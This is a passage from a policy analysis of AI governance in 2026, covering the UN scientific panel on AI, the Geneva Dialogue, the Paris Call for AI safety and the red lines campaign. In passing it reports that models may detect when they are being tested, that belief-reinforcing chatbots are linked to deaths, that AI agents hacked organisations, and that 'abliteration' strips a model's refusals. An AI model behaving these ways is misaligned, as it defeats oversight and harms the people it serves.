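The panel's members come from 37 countries, but fewer of them work in poorer countries than their nationalities suggest. At least four of the eight Africans work at universities in Europe or North America. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian NGO, welcomes the cultural and gender balance (19 women and 21 men) but notes a clear bias towards computer science and engineering. It counts only one member each from fields such as law, medicine and philosophy.

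### What the panel reported in July 2026

The panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Dialogue. Ressa told reporters at the launch that members had written it in about a month and a half, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first full report is due in 2027. The main findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) are these:

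- **Progress:** the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.
- **Testing:** developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and some models may be able to tell when someone is testing them.
- **Concentration:** the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent.
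- **Languages:** AI works well in only a few of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, one translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".
- **Children and mental health:** AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are spreading, and the panel reports a link between chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs and several severe mental health incidents, including deaths.
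- **Jobs:** employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect.
- **Governance:** more than 40 types of rules and voluntary schemes exist, but few people measure whether they work.

The panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, including how AI will affect economic growth and how much it raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

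Bengio had defended the narrow scope of the International AI Safety Report by saying that the UN panel could cover wider effects. The panel's preliminary report partly supports his argument, since it covers discrimination, privacy and children's rights. But Tucker and colleagues think it emphasises frontier AI and catastrophe too much, and harm from existing systems too little. They also ask how members ranked the topics, which the panel has not explained.

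### How outside evidence got in

The panel wrote its first report before consulting widely. Members describe the report as a foundation for consulting outside experts later. They had met 60 times online and once in person for three days, which left little time to invite evidence and read the replies.

NGOs' research still reached the report because members drew on published work, listing 386 references. METR's measurements support the finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Epoch AI, a research institute, supplied the data for the chart of test scores. Members also cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, on AI-generated images of child abuse, and Common Sense Media, an American NGO, on teenagers' use of AI companions. As with the International AI Safety Report, an NGO could get its work into the text by publishing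 a measurement that the writers needed.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel criticises companies for testing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from companies and groups close to them. Their example of the doubling time is weak because METR is a non-profit that does not build the models it tests, although it has good relations with some of the companies. The criticism is fairer where the panel had to use what developers chose to disclose.

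Tucker and colleagues also wanted more information about the panel's donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The panel names them but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of undue influence. They were also unsure whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as governments do with the climate panel's summaries. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the findings need no UN approval, and the panel says it had full discretion over the content.

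It is less clear how the members settle disagreements. In February, Britain urged them to agree on a procedure and publish it. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for one, and complained that the report presents a "smoothed broad consensus" although the panel is supposed to record disagreements. Ressa sees the consensus as a strength. She told reporters that the most contested findings needed the most evidence, so the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". They may both be right, since a finding that 40 people from 37 countries accept is hard to dismiss, but a government would also want to know which warnings the panel left out and why.

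### Bengio's several roles

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, founded the institute that supplies part of its secretariat, and helps to run an NGO. He also helped to plan the *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities. The UN panel's members elected him and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, under a rule that requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

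His experience was useful to a panel with so little time. Members could build on the other report, published in February. They cite it repeatedly and adopted its idea of an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Because of this overlap, governments that took no part in the British-run report received some of the same evidence through the UN.

Readers may mistake the two reports for independent confirmation of each other. If the first report overestimated how often AI models detect that they are being tested, and the second repeated the estimate, a minister might conclude that two international panels had checked it, even though the second had relied on the first and the same person had led both. Tucker and colleagues say, without naming anyone, that the UN panel's priorities mirror the research of some of its most prominent members.

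Bengio has less control over the UN report than over the International AI Safety Report, where he makes the final decisions. Ressa's main concern is disinformation, and the panel includes specialists in children's rights, health and African languages. For a report that members wrote in six weeks, the benefit of Bengio's experience probably outweighed the risk of a narrow view. The panel will have time to find more of its own evidence for the full report, so relying heavily on the International AI Safety Report would be harder to justify.

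Bengio told reporters that both co-chairs also take part in policy debates outside the panel. He argued that scientists should speak up, but that the panel itself must keep evidence separate from preferences. That rule is sensible, though readers may not always know which role he is speaking in.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside two other UN technology conferences. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's cyber talks, and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The programme combined a session for senior government representatives, a presentation of the panel's report, and thematic discussions. The UN streamed it online.

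All UN members could take part in the Dialogue alongside NGOs, companies, universities and technical bodies. The resolution has no procedure for accrediting NGOs and gives no government a right to object to one, so NGOs did not face the formal veto that López had to deal with in the cyber talks. But it does not guarantee them speaking time. Its only provision for a particular group is the session for governments.

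Before the meeting, governments, NGOs, companies and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, according to a United Nations (2026) announcement. The announcement does not break the total down by sender or subject. The co-chairs had to choose the main topics and write a summary of the Dialogue, but the resolution did not oblige them to answer the submissions or say which ones they had used.

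The submissions probably did not determine the Dialogue's four themes. Each theme closely matches a topic that governments had listed in the resolution almost a year earlier.

| Theme in Geneva | Topic in the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps and "artificial intelligence divides" |
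| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems |
| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Respect for, and protection and promotion of, human rights |

Submissions could still have influenced what speakers said under each heading and what the co-chairs put in their summary. To show this, a researcher would have to find a specific NGO proposal that was in the summary but not in the resolution or in governments' own submissions. Agreement on general points would prove little, because hundreds of the submissions could have made the same points. For example, IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that participants wanted cooperation based on science to deal with trust, equity and accessibility.

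The Dialogue could not produce an agreement because governments had not given it a text to negotiate. The co-chairs' summary is their own account of the discussion and commits nobody to anything. NGOs therefore had no draft to amend. They could put an idea to many governments at once, but would then have to persuade some of them to pursue it elsewhere.

### Supporters and sceptics

Supporters of the two bodies want different things from them. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, hopes for a fairer say in AI governance and help with technology and finance (G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026)). The panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The EU puts more emphasis on scientific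 independence and including stakeholders.

A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the panel for reaching a high degree of consensus so quickly. The centre sees the preliminary report as a template that the panel can expand and revise.

The United States called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its delegate said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" important technologies. This is wrong about the panel, which cannot regulate anything or even recommend a rule. The United States has better reason to expect that other governments will use the panel's findings to argue for regulation, as Guterres has done.

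Chesterman's doubts are about companies. In the Global Digital Compact, governments committed to making their technology laws comply with international human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. The new bodies have the same weakness, because neither can require a company to disclose a test result or delay a model's release.

Reporters at the launch asked whether a panel that makes no recommendations could be much use. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test models before release. The question was topical because the US government had just lifted an order that, according to Tucker and colleagues, made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. An AFP reporter said that climate scientists had spent years describing the problem and it "didn't work".

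Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel and make its evidence less credible. He said finding agreement on policy was the Dialogue's job. This is a good reason to separate the two bodies, but it depends on the Dialogue finding that agreement, and the first Dialogue had nothing to negotiate.

### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports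 that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He also wanted to hold AI companies to account, as governments already do with the makers of aircraft and medicines. His requests address problems the panel described in July, especially the lack of common tests and independent checks. The NGOs whose research the panel used are therefore indirectly connected to the proposal, but this does not show that they caused it. Guterres had already named safety and transparency among his priorities at the Dialogue.

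A secretary-general can propose a framework but cannot make governments negotiate one. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to press for it.

The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it, according to Mila, Bengio's institute. The Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These consultations are the most obvious place to start work on Guterres's framework. NGOs that want something specific in it should reach the co-chairs and sympathetic governments before governments settle their positions.

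Any common understandings will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, two months before Guterres's deadline. Governments can also decide at that review whether to keep the panel and the Dialogue. The United States may oppose them again, but it cannot end them alone if the question goes to a vote.

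## The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, two weeks before Guterres asked governments for a global framework, six governments, ten AI companies and four non-profits signed a declaration in Paris. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is not legally binding and deals with frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Its name echoes that of the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. Two of the people who signed for the non-profits had earlier backed a campaign for much stricter limits on AI, so the declaration can be compared with what that campaign wanted.

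### The meeting at the Élysée

President Macron called and chaired the meeting. Three days beforehand, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that he was inviting researchers, practitioners and industry figures under an initiative called Global Tech Thinkers. About 50 people took part, in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham also joined (Prime Minister's Office, *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026).

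The French presidency published the text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the same evening. Officials had almost certainly drafted most of it before the meeting, as hosts of AI summits usually do, but no draft is public.

### Who signed

Governments published different lists of signatories. The table compares the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

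| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Hugging Face, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Non-profits | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

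The Dutch government did not explain why its list omitted Sakana AI and the non-profits. It introduced the list as one of heads of government and chief executives, which may be why it left out the non-profits. Britain had declined to sign the 2025 Paris summit statement partly because it wanted more on national security, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The new text covers security at length.

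Yoshua Bengio signed for LawZero. Henry Papadatos signed for SaferAI, which works on how companies manage AI risks. Nicolas Miailhe signed for AI Safety Connect, which brings officials, companies and researchers together at private events. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde signed for Ifri, a Paris think tank on international relations. She runs its centre on the geopolitics of technology and wrote *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (2025), a study of global AI governance. All four organisations specialise in AI safety or foreign policy, and no trade union, consumer body or human rights group signed.

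The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent's presence did not commit the US government, and the White House had already opposed global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so they do not object to every voluntary promise. The American absence matters especially because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, so none of the governments that signed is their home regulator.

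### Firm and conditional promises

In the table, "firm" means that the signatories attached no condition to a promise. Nobody can enforce any of them.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common one | Firm, but with no deadline |
| Test results | Signatories will publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format and create a public repository | Firm, but they can decide what is sensitive |
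| Safety standards | Signatories will ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Firm, but only where such standards exist |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Firm |
| Outside testing | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Conditional |
| Shutdown | Developers will have mechanisms to shut down models "within their control" | Firm |
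| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks | Firm |
| Incident alerts | Signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements | Firm in principle, but with no specific duties |
| Liability | Governments "recognize the need" for clear responsibility in case of large-scale damage | No promise to act |
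| Removal of safeguards | Developers acknowledge the risk, including from "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing requests | No promise to act |

The clauses on outside testing are hard to reconcile. In one paragraph, all signatories commit to safety standards backed by "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". In the next, developers promise to support independent evaluators only where appropriate, and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". If a non-profit asked for three weeks with a new model before release, and the company offered three days because that is what it gave last time, the non-profit could cite the first paragraph and the company the second. No one is responsible for settling such disputes, so the company would probably get its way.

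The shutdown promise is more demanding. It covers training and a company's internal use of a model, where outsiders see least, and it is not qualified by "where appropriate". But it only requires a company to have a shutdown switch and does not oblige the company to use it in any particular situation. The switch also cannot stop copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mistral AI, a signatory, publishes such models.

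Macron said afterwards that everyone present had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and making developers responsible. The commitment on alerts is very general. The signatories committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and having early warning systems, but they said only that they saw value in strengthening existing arrangements and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" when it came to how these would work. They did not define a serious incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

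### What the red lines campaign wanted

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open letter that asks governments to agree on things AI must never do. Three non-profits organised it: CeSIA, a Paris centre for AI safety; the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley; and The Future Society. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio, announced it at the UN in New York on 22 September 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Global call for AI red lines*.

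Its main demand was an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. A report from The Verge, *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*, quotes CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, as saying the aim was to prevent "large-scale, potentially irreversible risks before they happen". The organisers let governments choose the lines but suggested some, such as bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI systems that impersonate people. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates* noted that other suggested lines would have ruled out AI that copies itself or that people cannot switch off immediately.

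About 200 prominent people signed at the start. The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, now lists more than 300, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, and over 90 organisations. Bengio and Papadatos signed, as did Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. People from China also signed, including Jie Tang, the founder of the AI company Z.ai, whereas no Chinese company or official signed the Paris declaration. But these people signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit the companies they work for or the governments they once served in.

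The organisers then worked on making the idea more precise. The Future Society held a closed session on red lines at its Athens Roundtable, where 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify which risks were unacceptable. Staff of leading AI companies, national AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO took part, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). CeSIA meanwhile published survey results, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, in which large majorities of French people supported international red lines, mandatory independent audits, stricter legal liability for AI providers and mandatory incident reporting.

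### How much of it reached the declaration

| Demand | The Paris declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International red lines by the end of 2026 | No forbidden uses or behaviours, and no common risk limits | Omitted |
| No AI that people cannot switch off at once | Developers will have shutdown mechanisms for models within their control | Partly met |
| Mandatory independent audits | Developers support outside testing where appropriate | Softened |
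| Mandatory incident reporting | Signatories commit to reporting in general, with no rules on what to report or when | Softened |
| Stricter liability | Governments see a need for clarity | Softened |

The first two demands come from the campaign and its suggestions, and the other three from the measures in CeSIA's survey. The declaration names several dangers that worried the campaign, including misuse of AI for cyber attacks or biological weapons and loss of control over a model. But it treats them as risks to evaluate and manage, whereas the campaign wanted governments to define the limit. The declaration also leaves out other problems listed in the open letter, such as mass unemployment, disinformation and the manipulation of children.

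The Seoul commitments of 2024 came closer to a red line than the Paris Call does, because companies promised to hold back a model if they could not make its risks tolerable. The Call cites those commitments as a foundation but does not repeat the promise.

### Looking for the NGOs' hand in the text

There is no direct public evidence that an NGO wrote any part of the declaration or brought the parties together. Macron issued the invitations. The preamble names the initiatives the declaration builds on: the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting at Evian, a Security Council meeting of 23 September and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Governments led all of these, and the list does not include the red lines campaign. On 21 September, leaders of more than twenty countries had asked in the "Call for Control" for stronger human supervision of the most advanced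 systems. France was not among the first to sign it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

The shutdown clause is the nearest match to the campaign's proposals, but it would probably have appeared without the campaign. The OECD's members had already added safe shutdown to their principles in 2024. By autumn 2026 governments and companies also had a more pressing reason to want it, because AI agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully (Scott, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

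Some of the NGOs had good contacts among the participants. AI Safety Connect hosted a presentation of the red lines campaign at UN headquarters in September 2025, at an event for about 100 people from governments, AI companies and other organisations. CeSIA worked on a *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026) with the Paris Peace Forum, the conference that opened on the day of the Élysée meeting. The consultation's questionnaire went to researchers in May. The NGOs could have reached the drafters through these contacts, but the contacts alone do not establish that they did.

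The form of the declaration may also have had a non-governmental precedent. A February 2025 report (archived by Longterm Wiki) from a foresight group attached to the 2018 Paris Call recommended that call as a model for cooperation on AI risks. But Macron launched the 2018 call himself, so he is unlikely to have needed the report to think of it.

Canada's copy lists "transparency, incident reporting and risk management" as areas that need urgent results, and the French and Dutch copies add "verification". Someone presumably asked for the extra word after Canada had received its copy. An NGO, a company or another government could have made the request, and only the drafters' correspondence would show which.

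### Whether an NGO should sign

Organisations have a practical reason to sign because most of the work has yet to be done. Governments, researchers and developers have promised a common evaluation framework and a public repository of test results, and they see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents. Someone will have to decide which tests count and what "non-sensitive" means. SaferAI and LawZero have expertise on such questions, and an organisation that endorsed the text can more easily ask to join the work. It can also hold OpenAI or Microsoft to a promise both made in public.

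However, the declaration gives its non-profit signatories no seat, vote or right to see drafts. It creates no secretariat and sets no date for another meeting. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, did not mention the non-profit signatories. An NGO that signed to gain a place in the follow-up work relies on the French government's goodwill, much as NGOs at the AI summits rely on each host.

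Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, the main critic, said the declaration lacked teeth. CeSIA appears on neither list of signatories. The text supports the criticism, since it has no deadlines, no penalties, no body to check compliance and no level of risk at which a company must stop. A government or company can still point to the respected safety groups that signed it. Bengio's name is especially useful for this because he leads two of the main international assessments of AI risk. The danger for the campaign is that governments will treat the declaration as their answer to the demand for red lines, even though it contains none.

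NGOs that sign can still speak out, though. Bengio has also joined hundreds of scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, a much stronger measure than anything agreed in Paris. NGOs can also divide the work, with some signing and others criticising. Pause IA, a French group that wants to halt the race to build more powerful AI, called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty (Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). The march came too late to affect the declaration, but it was aimed at the American and Chinese governments, the most obvious non-signatories.

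Signing looks reasonable for a group that can contribute to the technical work and is willing to say publicly what the text lacks. It looks much less reasonable for a group whose main demand is a ban, since its signature would add little to the follow-up and might weaken its own campaign. The case for having signed will be much weaker if France has organised no technical meetings with outside experts by mid-2027.

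### From Paris to Manchester

The declaration remains open to new signatories. Britain has the clearest plan for taking its subject further. In September 2026, before Macron's meeting in Paris, Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to act as an "honest broker" for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain repeated its aim of taking international norms to the G20 after the meeting.

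On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's elements. All three overlap with the Paris declaration, so the British text could make some of the declaration's conditional promises firmer. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. British NGOs that want binding rules therefore have a reason to care about the G20 even if they doubt that it will achieve much, because a weak compact could also delay domestic law.

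The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and normally adopts its declarations by consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico, describes American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Its headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that a smaller group of countries could go ahead if consensus fails. Britain could then have a stronger text backed by fewer countries, an option that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have also considered.

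G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), nearly eleven months after the red lines campaign's deadline. NGOs have most of a year to make their case, but governments will settle their positions sooner. In earlier years NGOs sent recommendations to the G20 through an official civil society group, the C20, which does not negotiate the leaders' text. An NGO that wants a red line in the compact will probably do better to persuade officials in London and a few other capitals in the first months of 2027.
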